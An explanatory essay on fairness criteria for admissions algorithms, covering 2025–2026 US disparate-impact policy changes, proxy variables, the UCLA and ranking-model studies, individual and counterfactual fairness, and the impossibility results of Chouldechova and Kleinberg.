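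On 19 October 2026, the Court agreed to hear a similar case from Montgomery County, Maryland. After the county began considering poverty at applicants' schools, the share of Asian American students at its selective middle schools fell. The county now holds a lottery among students who score high enough on standardised tests, and it requires higher scores from students at richer schools, where Asian American students are concentrated. The lower courts dismissed the parents' lawsuit because Asian American students were not under-represented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group claiming intentional discrimination must show that a neutral policy harmed it disproportionately. They had turned away two similar cases since the 2023 ruling, as Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split* reports.

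The choice of comparison could decide such a case. Suppose the college in the example adopts a neutral rule in order to move 60 places from A to B, leaving A with 440 and B with 360. A has half the applicants and 55% of the places, so a comparison with the applicant pool shows no harm to A, but a comparison with the old policy shows a loss of 60 places. The first comparison in effect uses demographic parity as the dividing line, because A has no claim until its admission rate falls below B's. The Montgomery County parents object that a government could then set a racial target, reach it by neutral means and avoid any inquiry into its motives. The county replies that its lottery is colour-blind.

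### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

For decades, federal regulations under Title VI prohibited some practices because of their unequal effects (disparate impact), even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations on 10 December. The Department of Education did the same in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 24 July 2026. According to K-12 Dive, the department issued the rule without first seeking public comment.

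The Justice Department gave two main reasons. First, Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). That decision also stopped private individuals from suing under the disparate-impact regulations. Second, an institution that fears liability for unequal results has to count people by race, and may then adjust its decisions to make the results more equal. By this argument, penalising a college for failing demographic parity encourages it to use race to achieve parity.

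As a result, a college that admits 50% of one group's applicants and 30% of another's no longer violates these departments' Title VI regulations merely because of the gap. The lawyers Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) explain in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* that the Education Department's civil rights office now investigates only claims of intentional discrimination. They expected a legal challenge to the new rule and note that state civil rights laws, federal employment law and existing requirements to keep data still apply.

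The government has meanwhile taken a strict view of neutral criteria that it believes serve racial aims. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi advised recipients of federal funds to evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. The law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between this guidance and the December rule. In August 2026, the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of favouring Black applicants over white and Asian ones. Harmeet Dhillon, a senior department official, said it was illegal to use essay questions about diversity to identify applicants of preferred races, according to Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026). By November, the Justice and Education Departments had also withdrawn seven civil rights guidance documents, including guidance on race-conscious admissions, as The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments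 Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reports.

These policies are consistent if only intent matters. A college may use a test that produces a racial gap it didn't seek, but it may not choose a neutral criterion in order to close the gap. Intent is hard to infer from a classifier with hundreds of attributes, each of which might have an academic justification. To show that none of them is a racial proxy, a college also has to examine their racial effects, even though those effects alone no longer make it liable.

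### Why deleting an attribute does not delete the information

Suppose that 80% of B's applicants and 20% of A's live in the south of the city. The groups are the same size, so four in five applicants from the south belong to B. Suppose also that 60% of B's applicants and 30% of A's have a waiver of the application fee. If living in the south and having a waiver are unrelated within each group, the odds that a southern applicant with a waiver belongs to B are

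1 × (80/20) × (60/30) = 8

or eight to one, a probability of 89%. Each further attribute that differs between the groups multiplies the odds again. A classifier can therefore identify many applicants' groups from a file that doesn't mention them.

A proxy that works across all applicants may still be useless among those a selective college is choosing between. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, studied applicants to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The table shows each group's share of the 2004–2006 applicants whose families earned at least $100,000 or did not report an income, and its share of those whose families earned less than $40,000.

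| SAT mathematics score | Black, higher / lower income | Hispanic or Native American, higher / lower income |
|---|---|---|
| 700–720 | 1.0% / 1.0% | 4.6% / 5.4% |
| 580–600 | 3.9% / 4.6% | 11.4% / 26.6% |
| All applicants | 2.8% / 6.0% | 8.4% / 30.0% |

Overall, applicants from poorer families were about twice as likely to be Black, but among applicants who scored 700–720, income made no difference to that likelihood. A preference for poor applicants with high scores would therefore have done little to raise UCLA's share of Black students. It would have done more for Hispanic students if UCLA had been willing to admit applicants with middling scores.

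Whether a classifier uses a proxy depends on its training. If the score already contains everything relevant to an applicant's chance of being qualified, a program trained only to predict the label would not predict it any better by also using the district. The program may use the district if the labels are past decisions by people who considered race, because the district then helps to predict whom they favoured. It will use the district if its designers train it to equalise admission rates and prevent it from using group membership directly.

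### Reordering applicants within each group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examined what they call disparate learning processes in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* In these processes, the designers use group membership during training to narrow the gap in admission rates, but the finished classifier doesn't receive it as an input.

In the extreme case where the rest of the file reveals every applicant's group exactly, a classifier that isn't given group membership can still infer it and apply any rule a group-conscious college could have used. Lipton and colleagues argue that this should be no less legally suspect than using group membership openly.

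More often, the file only partly reveals group membership, and a blind classifier makes worse choices than separate cut-offs would. If the number of places for each group is fixed, separate cut-offs admit the applicants in each group with the highest chances of success. A blind classifier that admits the same number from each group either admits the same people or passes over some applicants for others in their group with lower chances.

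In the running example, suppose that the 80% and 20% shares hold in every score band, and that northern and southern applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified. The college wants to admit 400 people from each group but can use only score and district. Its best option is to move places from northern applicants in the 70% band to southern applicants in the 50% band. Only four in five of the applicants who lose places belong to A, and one in five of those who gain places also belongs to A, so the college has to move about 167 places to shift 100 from A to B.

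| Rule | Places, A / B | Places moved | Qualified entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 500 / 300 | 0 | 640 |
| Cut-offs by group | 400 / 400 | 100 | 620 |
| Cut-offs by district | 400 / 400 | 167 | 607 |

The college loses 33 qualified entrants with cut-offs by district, compared with 20 with cut-offs by group. With cut-offs by district, about 33 people in B who have a 70% chance of being qualified also lose their places because they live where most of A's applicants live, while about 33 people in A with a 50% chance get in because they live among B's applicants. If the district were a slightly weaker proxy for group, with 75% of B's applicants and 25% of A's in the south, the college would have to move 200 places and would lose 40 qualified entrants.

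Lipton and colleagues produced the same effect with invented hiring data. In the data, an employer had hired people on work experience alone. Men had more experience on average, and women had longer hair. When a blind program was trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women, it favoured long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men with less. Its accuracy at matching the original decisions fell from 96% to 74%.

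Lipton and colleagues also used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Sex was hard to predict from the files. Given one woman and one man at random, a program that estimated the probability of being female would give the woman the higher figure only 59% of the time. Training for parity still changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, including those of five women whose files resembled men's. The blind method raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with less than one percentage point more error.

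Five women is a small number, and the bias was artificial. The experiments also tested only one blind method, an approximate one, so they don't show how much a better method, such as the "bias score" of Chen and colleagues, would lose. But the argument about choosing the best applicants within each group applies to every blind method.

### What a partly blind process cost UCLA

California's Proposition 209 had barred the state's public universities from considering race since the class that entered in 1998. In 2006, protesters objected to how few Black students UCLA enrolled. The university replaced separate scores for academic record, personal qualities and "life challenges" with one overall score that readers gave each file. Zitzewitz compared its decisions before and after the change, using records two researchers had obtained through public records requests.

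His theory starts from a test that a court might use to detect racial preference, which asks whether race still helps to explain decisions after accounting for the rest of the file. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the college admits applicant *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Let *u*ᵢ be 1 if the applicant belongs to an under-represented minority, and let *x*ᵢ be the non-racial facts that the court takes into account. A college passes the test if

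Σ *y*ᵢ*u*ᵢ = Σ *y*ᵢ E(*u*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

The left side is the number of minority applicants the college admits, and the right side is the number an observer would expect from the files of everyone it admits. To admit more minority applicants and still pass the test, the college has to admit more applicants whose files make them look likely to belong to a minority, whatever their actual race.

UCLA's decisions changed roughly as the theory predicts. Test scores and family disadvantage counted for much less, and school grades for more. The Black share of admitted students rose from 2.3% to 3.7%. But the admission rate for applicants with high scores and disadvantaged backgrounds fell from 76% to 67%. Among Black applicants in this group, it fell from 74% to 53%, although there were fewer than 80 of them in each period.

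Zitzewitz measured the loss with an index of what UCLA had valued before 2006, which combined test scores, grades and disadvantage. Had UCLA applied its old preferences to the new applicants, admitted students would have averaged 3.324. Moving places directly between groups to reach the new racial mix would have lowered that average to 3.280, a loss of 0.044. The actual average was 3.117, a loss of 0.207, or 4.7 times as much. A second calculation put the ratio at 4.4. The new process also changed about five times as many decisions as moving places directly would have.

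Under UCLA's new process, Black applicants had a better chance of admission than others with similar scores, grades and family circumstances, and this advantage grew after 2006. The advantage doesn't prove that UCLA used race, because application readers could see information missing from the records, such as the name of the school and the intended major. Zitzewitz simulated a college that reached the same share of Black students without this advantage.

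| Simulated policy | Black | Hispanic or Native American | Average SAT (out of 2400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No racial preference | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2011 |
| Direct preference by race | 3.7% | 15.1% | 2003 |
| Fully blind preference | 3.7% | 25.6% | 1867 |

The loss from blindness was about 16 times the loss from direct preference here, but the ratio exaggerates the practical difference because the loss from direct preference was so small. The blind policy also admitted many more Hispanic students, which a college seeking diversity would count as a benefit. In the study of the real process, part of the measured loss arose because UCLA gave less weight to things it had valued before. A university that had changed its mind about the importance of test scores wouldn't consider that part a loss. Still, the losses to disadvantaged applicants with high scores don't depend on how the index is constructed.

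### Removing race from a ranking model

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of removing race from a model that had used it. They trained the model on 44,293 applications from three years and used it to rank 15,540 from the following year. They removed the 12 attributes that recorded race or ethnicity, retrained the model and compared the top 20% of each ranking. In another test, they removed 29 attributes that applicants can't control, including race, sex, citizenship and parents' education.

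| | With race | Without race | Without any uncontrollable attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Low-income applicants | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| Actually admitted or put on the waiting list | 47% | 49% | 46% |

Removing race reduced the share of under-represented minorities in the top group by 62%. The average test result rose only from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. When Lee and colleagues removed intended major instead, the minority share hardly changed, so the drop wasn't just due to having fewer attributes.

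The large fall also suggests that the remaining attributes were poor substitutes for race. The model was trained on decisions made when the university could consider race, so reconstructing the old preference from the other attributes would have improved its predictions. Yet the minority share fell almost to the 16% found among all applicants. Names and addresses might have revealed more about race, but the researchers had excluded them.

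The evidence about merit is weaker. Being admitted or put on the waiting list reflects the university's own past judgement, and only about two thirds of applicants sent test scores once doing so was optional. Most scores in the top group were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate those applicants. The study is good evidence that the old preference didn't bring in people with visibly weaker test scores, but it had no data on how anyone did at college, so it can't establish whether the people brought in would have done equally well.

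Removing race also made individual results less stable. Lee and colleagues trained each model 1,000 times on slightly different samples of past applications. When race was removed, the share of applicants who were in the top group almost every time fell from 9% to 5%, and the share whose result depended substantially on the sample rose from 31% to 42%.

Race can also improve the prediction itself. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued that a college that wants more Black students should still use the most accurate prediction it can make, including race, and then adjust the cut-offs to admit more of them. They tested this on national records of American students. For any given share of Black students admitted, a model that used race selected students who later earned better college grades than those selected by a model that ignored it. The same school record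 can predict different results in different groups, so a model that ignores race may rank Black applicants in the wrong order relative to one another.

### Why a blind college might drop a test

A college that can consider group membership is never worse off with an informative test, because it can use the information and correct any gap between groups by setting a different cut-off for each. A college that cares about the gap but can't consider group membership can't correct it without changing how it uses the test's information.

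In the running example, the groups differ in size only in the top band, which has 200 more applicants from A, and the bottom band, which has 200 more from B. If a blind college admits a share *p*₁ of the top band and *p*₅ of the bottom band, and has nothing but the score to go on, then

admitted from A − admitted from B = 200(*p*₁ − *p*₅)

Equal admission rates therefore require the college to admit the same share of the top and bottom bands. If it also never gives a lower band better odds than a higher one, it has to admit the same share of all five bands. Admission is then a lottery in which test scores play no part, and the college admits 400 qualified applicants, compared with 620 under cut-offs by group.

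Real colleges seldom insist on exact parity, and they can also use grades and essays. A college that cares strongly about a gap between groups may still prefer to drop a test that widens it, even though the test predicts success. This could help explain why the University of California, which can't consider race, stopped considering test scores.

Zitzewitz's simulation goes against the theory in UCLA's case. When the fully blind college also ignored tests, its students' average SAT score fell from 1867 to 1818, and the index fell from 2.56 to 1.86. Test scores were useful to the simulated college partly because applicants with low scores were more likely to be Black, so it could give credit for low scores. A real admissions office would struggle to defend doing this, and without that option the case for keeping the test is weaker than the simulation suggests.

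### A principle that does not rest on results

Defenders of group-blindness can accept all of these findings. They claim that a college wrongs an applicant if it counts her race against her, and that better average results for others don't cancel that wrong. Roberts wrote that a student must be treated according to "his or her experiences as an individual". On this view, applicants from A who lose their places under a scheme of equal rates have a complaint, however slightly the scheme reduces the number of qualified entrants.

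Supporters of group-blind admission can also say that the studies mostly measure the losses from pursuing a racial target covertly. A blind college with no target can use the common cut-off. The losses begin when it uses applicants' districts to try to equalize admission rates. On this reading, the findings of Lipton and colleagues and of Zitzewitz are a reason to give up the target, although someone who thinks the target is just will see the same evidence as a reason to allow group cut-offs.

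This reply doesn't cover cases where group membership would improve the prediction. Because women in the College Board's data earned better grades than predicted, a college that refuses to consider sex will reject some women and admit men who will probably earn lower grades, with no group target involved. A defender can say that each woman deserves to be judged on her own record instead of an average for women. However, a score is also an average over past applicants with similar files, and applicants have no more control over their parents' education than over their sex. So the principle needs a reason to treat race and sex differently from other attributes. The most persuasive reason is the history of using race to rank people, but Sotomayor draws on the same history to argue for race-conscious admissions.

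Defenders must also decide how far the principle extends to proxies. If it forbids only using race as an input, it allows the cut-offs by district that take places from strong applicants in B. If it also forbids choosing neutral criteria for their racial effects, it may allow a rule at a college that wanted to help poor applicants and forbid the same rule at a college that wanted to change its racial mix. A preference for poor applicants can at least be defended on grounds other than race, since a good record achieved in poverty may show more ability than the same record achieved in comfort. UCLA's old process gave substantial credit for disadvantage, and the university cut most of that credit when it set out to admit more Black students.

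## The case for treating similar applicants alike

Cut-offs by district gave groups A and B equal admission rates but did not help the northern applicants from B who lost their places. Some researchers conclude that a college owes fairness to each applicant, and that equalising group averages is the wrong goal. They argue that the college should treat two applicants alike if they are alike in the respects that matter to the decision.

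Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) note in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a college can admit groups at equal rates and still, without ill will, choose the wrong people from one of them. For example, it might look for applicants with a background in finance without realising that one group steers its most talented students into science.

### A limit on unequal chances

Dwork and colleagues propose a condition that applies to every pair of applicants. Let *p*(*x*) be applicant *x*'s chance of admission, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a number that measures how different *x* and *y* are for the purpose of this decision. The condition is

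|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

If the distance between two applicants is 0.1, their chances of admission may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A lottery open to everyone always satisfies the condition, so the college also needs an aim, such as admitting as many qualified applicants as possible. It can then find the rule that best serves this aim within the limits by solving a linear program.

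How similarly the college must treat two applicants then depends on how it measures the distance between them. Suppose two applicants both scored 1400 on the SAT, but one comes from a family earning $30,000 a year and the other from a family earning $200,000. The table gives three distances the college might use, each starting from the difference in SAT scores divided by 1,000.

| How the college measures distance | Distance between the two | Largest permitted gap in their chances |
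|---|---|---|
| SAT score alone | 0 | None |
| SAT score, after adding 100 points for low income | 0.1 | 10 percentage points |
| SAT score, plus 0.5 if only one can pay full fees | 0.5 | 50 percentage points |

The second distance also makes the poorer applicant identical to a richer one with a score of 1500, so the two must have equal chances. If the college prefers 1500 to 1400 among its richer applicants, the poorer applicant benefits. Under the third distance, the college can favour the richer applicant heavily without violating the condition, because the condition limits the size of a difference in treatment but not its direction.

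Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable distance is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) suggests building an approximate distance from the judgements of a fair-minded human arbiter, who would compare applicants with a few representative individuals. But *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that people disagree about what makes two individuals similar, and *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the principle of consistency empty without a substantive account of fairness. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) adds that institutions can manipulate the condition when they predict scores. These objections are right that the condition can't settle what fairness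 is, but it is useful in practice because a college would have to publish its distance, and applicants could then dispute the 0.5 for fees.

### What the condition does to a cut-off

A sharp cut-off can violate the condition even if it treats both groups identically. In the running example, suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. Applicants in the 70% and 50% bands are then only 0.2 apart, but the common cut-off admits everyone in the first band and no one in the second. The best rule that satisfies the condition gives the five bands chances of 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. It admits 480 people from A and 320 from B. Of these 800 people, 560 are qualified, compared with 640 under the common cut-off. If the college multiplied every distance by five, the condition would allow the common cut-off.

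The distance also determines how unequal the groups' admission rates can be. Dwork and colleagues prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance that applicants would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. To turn A's distribution into B's, 20% of applicants must move from the top band to the bottom one, a distance of 0.8, so the gap can't exceed 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. The rule above reaches that limit, with rates of 48% and 32%.

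Supporters of affirmative action can therefore pursue equal rates by changing how the distance between applicants is measured. Dwork and colleagues describe one philosophy behind affirmative action, which holds that unequal resources have left some potential undeveloped, so the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should be treated as similar to the strongest members of the other group. If the college compared applicants by rank within their own group, the earthmover distance between A and B would be zero, and any rule that satisfied the condition would admit both groups at equal rates.

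### The same applicant in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each applicant with the person she would have been in a different group. A decision is counterfactually fair if, for an applicant with file *x* in group *g*, and for any other group *g*′,

P(admitted if in *g* | file *x*, group *g*) = P(admitted if in *g*′ | file *x*, group *g*)

Both sides concern the same applicant. Changing her group may also change her school, her test scores and anything else that group membership affects, so the criterion requires much more than changing one entry in her file. To work out what else would change, the college needs a causal model, a diagram of what influences what with an equation for each influence.

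Meeting the criterion can require using race. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer that includes race in a linear prediction can separate the two reasons for choosing red and charge only for aggression.

### Predicting grades at law school

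Their main example uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict first-year average grades (FYA) from earlier college grades (GPA) and the law school admission test (LSAT), without letting race or sex affect the prediction. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had affected all three measures, so they couldn't use any of them directly. They assumed instead that each student has an unobserved amount of "knowledge", *K*. In their diagram, arrows run from race, sex and knowledge to GPA, LSAT and FYA, and no arrow connects knowledge with race or sex. With *R* for race and *S* for sex, the equations are

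GPA ~ Normal(*b*₁ + *k*₁*K* + *r*₁*R* + *s*₁*S*, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(*b*₂ + *k*₂*K* + *r*₂*R* + *s*₂*S*))

FYA ~ Normal(*k*₃*K* + *r*₃*R* + *s*₃*S*, 1)

*K* ~ Normal(0, 1)

The small letters are weights that a program estimates from the data. The program then uses each student's race, sex and scores to calculate the likely values of *K*, and a second program predicts first-year grades from *K* alone. If two students have the same scores but one belongs to a group with lower average scores, the model gives that student a higher estimate of knowledge.

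A second version replaces knowledge with the part of each score that race and sex don't predict. Suppose two students scored 38 on the LSAT, and race and sex alone would predict 36 for one and 30 for the other. The program would use 2 for the first student and 8 for the second. This adjustment depends on race, so it would conflict with the 2023 Supreme Court ruling on race in admissions if an American college tried it.

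The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) on students whom the program had not seen.

| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
| GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Unexplained parts of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictions had errors 5% to 6% larger than those of the most accurate model. Kusner and colleagues also used their fitted model to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, though less for the one that ignored race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because sex hardly affected GPA or LSAT in the fitted model.

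Newer methods lose less accuracy. On the same survey, restricted to Black and white students, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports an error of 1.054 for its method and 1.086 for prediction from inferred knowledge. A rival method had an error of 1.052 but left about ten times as much unfairness.

All these results depend on the diagram, which assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every racial group and so attributes every average difference in scores to the effects of race. The survey covers only people admitted to law school. If the schools required similar scores from everyone, students who had overcome disadvantages would have more knowledge on average than their classmates, which contradicts the diagram. Kilbertus warns that a classifier built on a wrong diagram can be unfair in use, and offers tools to estimate how unfair it becomes if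 there are unrecorded causes. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that complete diagrams are rarely available.

Some critics also doubt that it makes sense to treat race as a cause, since nobody can change a person's race and let the rest of her life follow from that change. Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" is shorthand for many narrower influences, and that researchers can test some of them, for example by changing the names on job applications.

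### Is this demographic parity again?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal model adds little. If a prediction depends only on a quantity that is unrelated to group, such as *K*, its distribution must be the same in every group. They also claim that, conversely, anyone can make a prediction with equal rates counterfactually fair by declaring the prediction itself to be the hidden quantity.

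Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, rejects the reverse claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Suppose the college treats the 350th applicant in A exactly like the 350th in B. The admission rates are equal, but the 350th applicant in A might have ranked 100th or 600th if she had belonged to B. No experiment can reveal her other rank, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. According to Silva, even the first claim holds only for simple diagrams and fails when some other factor is connected to both group membership and the attributes in the file.

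Silva is right about the logic, but he can distinguish counterfactual fairness from equal rates only by making an assumption about individuals that no data can confirm. Kusner and colleagues had conceded this in 2017, describing such assumptions as conjectures that should be open to revision.

In the simple diagrams, counterfactual fairness shares a weakness of demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates for men and women at Berkeley if no hidden factor affects the data. Berkeley would therefore have failed this criterion in 1973 even if every department had been impartial, because women applied more often to selective departments. *Path-specific fairness* avoids this by ruling out only some of the ways a protected trait can affect admission. A college might let sex affect admission through the choice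 of department, or let race affect it through preparation for college but not through access to test coaching.

### More graduates and more diversity

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to study what happens to a college that adopts such criteria. The college could admit half of its 100,000 applicants. A third of the applicants belonged to a target group with fewer educational opportunities, which lowered their preparation and test scores. The college knew only each applicant's race and test score, and it valued both admitting students who would graduate and admitting members of the target group.

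The study compared five criteria. Two were counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. The other three concern what would happen if the college admitted an applicant:

- *Counterfactual equalised odds* requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- *Principal fairness* also takes into account whether applicants would graduate somewhere else if rejected.
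- *Counterfactual predictive parity* requires that equal shares of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted.

For every criterion, even the best policy that satisfied it produced fewer graduates and admitted fewer members of the target group than some other policy.

In the running example, if "qualified" means that an applicant would graduate if admitted, counterfactual equalised odds is the same as ordinary equalised odds. Under this criterion, the college admits 364 people from B and 624 qualified applicants in all. With separate cut-offs, it could admit more of both, with 370 people from B and 626 qualified applicants in all.

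Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is nearly always so, under these conditions:

- Decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room. They differ only in how much they value diversity.
- Each group contains some applicants worth admitting.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, with no large cluster of applicants at exactly one value. (The five score bands break this condition, although the result holds there anyway.)
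- If a criterion compares applicants within categories, the number of categories is finite and every group can appear in the relevant ones.

The theorem covers all the criteria except counterfactual predictive parity, which has a separate proof under narrower assumptions about the groups' chances of graduating. "Nearly always" means the exceptions are coincidences, like a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

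The proof starts from the fact that any policy that can't be improved on both counts must use a cut-off for each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. If the college chooses the cut-offs to equalise admission rates among future graduates, it can't also adjust them to equalise the rates among applicants who would not graduate. Those rates will match only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would make them differ. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) finds a similar restriction when it requires counterfactual fairness in both decisions and their outcomes. At most one policy satisfies both requirements, and often none does.

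### When everyone gets the same chance

In the simulation, the best policy under counterfactual fairness admitted every applicant with a probability of one half, whatever their score. A short argument explains why. Let *d*(*x*) be the chance of admission for an applicant with file *x*, and let *x*\* be a file with the highest chance. If the applicant had belonged to the other group, she might have had any of several files. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires

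*d*(*x*\*) = Σ *d*(*x*) · P(she would have had file *x*)

where the sum covers all files in the other group. The right-hand side is an average, and an average can equal the highest chance only if everything in it is equally high. So everyone in the other group has that chance. Applying the same equation to any remaining applicant gives her the same chance too.

The argument requires that there are finitely many possible files, that any applicant could have had any file in the other group, and that group membership affects everything in the file. If the file also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, the college could admit people by age alone.

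The result changes if belonging to another group would shift everyone's score by the same amount, as the second law-school model in effect assumes. The college could then satisfy the criterion with two cut-offs that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. In the running example, the college cannot find out how applicants would have ranked in the other group. If every applicant would have kept her rank, it could give 400 places to each group and admit 620 qualified applicants. If any applicant might have landed in any band, it would have to hold a lottery and would admit only 400 qualified applicants.

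### Replies to the theorem

Silva doesn't discuss the theorem in detail, but the note contains a possible reply. Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a limit on the information that goes into a prediction. A college can predict each applicant's grades fairly and then pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from poor families, when it decides whom to admit. This reply defends the criterion as a rule for predictions, but not as a rule for decisions, which is how the 2017 paper introduced it.

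Another reply is that the theorem is only about graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks a college wrongs an applicant by letting her race affect whether she is admitted may accept fewer graduates and less diversity. That position is coherent, but it is hard to hold when the criterion leads to a lottery, because nothing an applicant has achieved affects her chances in a lottery.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would use causal reasoning to predict the results of each policy and choose the policy with the best results. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) takes up their admissions example and suggests comparing each group's graduation rate under a policy with the rate that group would have if the college didn't exist.

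Silva also considers the worry that a fair prediction doesn't help an applicant who is still more likely to fail. A college could use this as a reason to reject her for her own good. Silva answers that the college should share the burden of failure, for instance by helping struggling students transfer quickly to a more suitable programme.

### Binns's reconciliation

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that individual and group criteria don't rest on opposed principles. They conflict only when people combine them with different beliefs about why groups differ. If a college believes that unjust disadvantages lowered one group's average SAT score by 100 points, it can treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from outside it who scored 1600. The same belief would support equal admission rates. If the college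 believes that the gap comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores or require calibration within groups.

| Belief about the source of the gap | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust structures | Similar adjusted scores, similar treatment | Demographic parity |
| Personal choices | Similar raw scores, similar treatment | Calibration within groups |

Criteria in the same row are compatible, and the familiar conflict is between raw scores and demographic parity. On this account, an applicant who complains that someone with a lower score took her place is disputing the college's belief about disadvantage.

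This explains much of the disagreement, but the criteria in each row are not interchangeable. A college can satisfy demographic parity while choosing at random within one group, which individual fairness would rule out under a sensible measure of distance between applicants. People who agree that a group has lost 100 points on average can still disagree about a member who went to an excellent school and lost none. Adding 100 points to her score relies on a group average, which defenders of individual fairness want to avoid.

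Binns doubts that any classifier can avoid judging applicants by how similar people did in the past. Everyone with the same file gets the same result. If applicants have a right to be judged on their own circumstances, including facts that no form covers, a better measure of similarity won't satisfy that right, and the college needs a person who can look beyond the file.

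## Which criteria conflict and what each one costs

Some fairness criteria are incompatible when groups differ, whatever the reason for the difference. If two groups have different base rates of qualified applicants, a college generally can't give both groups the same error rates and also admit students from each who are equally likely to be qualified. Binns argues that people who disagree about fairness criteria mostly disagree about why groups differ.

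### Equal error rates and unequal precision

The conflict follows from an identity in the work of Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Write TPR and FPR for a group's true and false positive rates, and *p* for its base rate. Of the group's *N* applicants, *pN* are qualified and (1 − *p*)*N* are not, so the numbers of qualified and unqualified entrants are

TP = TPR × *pN*

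FP = FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*

Precision is the qualified share of the entrants, so FP/TP equals (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing the second line by the first and rearranging gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates will also differ.

In the running example, equalised odds gives both groups a true positive rate of 62.4% and a false positive rate of 17.6%. To find the precision, turn the identity round:

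precision/(1 − precision) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (TPR/FPR)

In both groups, qualified applicants are admitted at about 3.55 times the rate of unqualified ones. Group A has 58 qualified applicants for every 42 unqualified ones, which is odds of 1.38, so the odds that an admitted applicant from A is qualified are 1.38 × 3.55 = 4.90, or a probability of 83%. In group B, the odds rise from 0.72 to 2.57, or a probability of 72%. If the error rates were different but still equal across the groups, both probabilities would change, but the odds for A's admitted applicants would still be 1.9 times the odds for B's.

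Chouldechova used the identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The tool's high-risk category had roughly equal precision in both groups, so its error rates had to differ.

The conflict disappears only if precision is 100%, which makes the right-hand side of the identity zero in both groups, as in Google's teaching example where the college admits 40% of each group's qualified applicants and nobody else. A college can avoid the conflict this way if it can identify some applicants who are certain to succeed and has places only for them. The college in the running example can't, because even in its top band one applicant in ten is unqualified.

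### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores instead of decisions. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- Qualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.

The score in the running example meets only the first of the three conditions. It fails the other two because qualified applicants average 0.71 in group A and 0.60 in group B, while unqualified applicants average 0.40 in A and 0.29 in B. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

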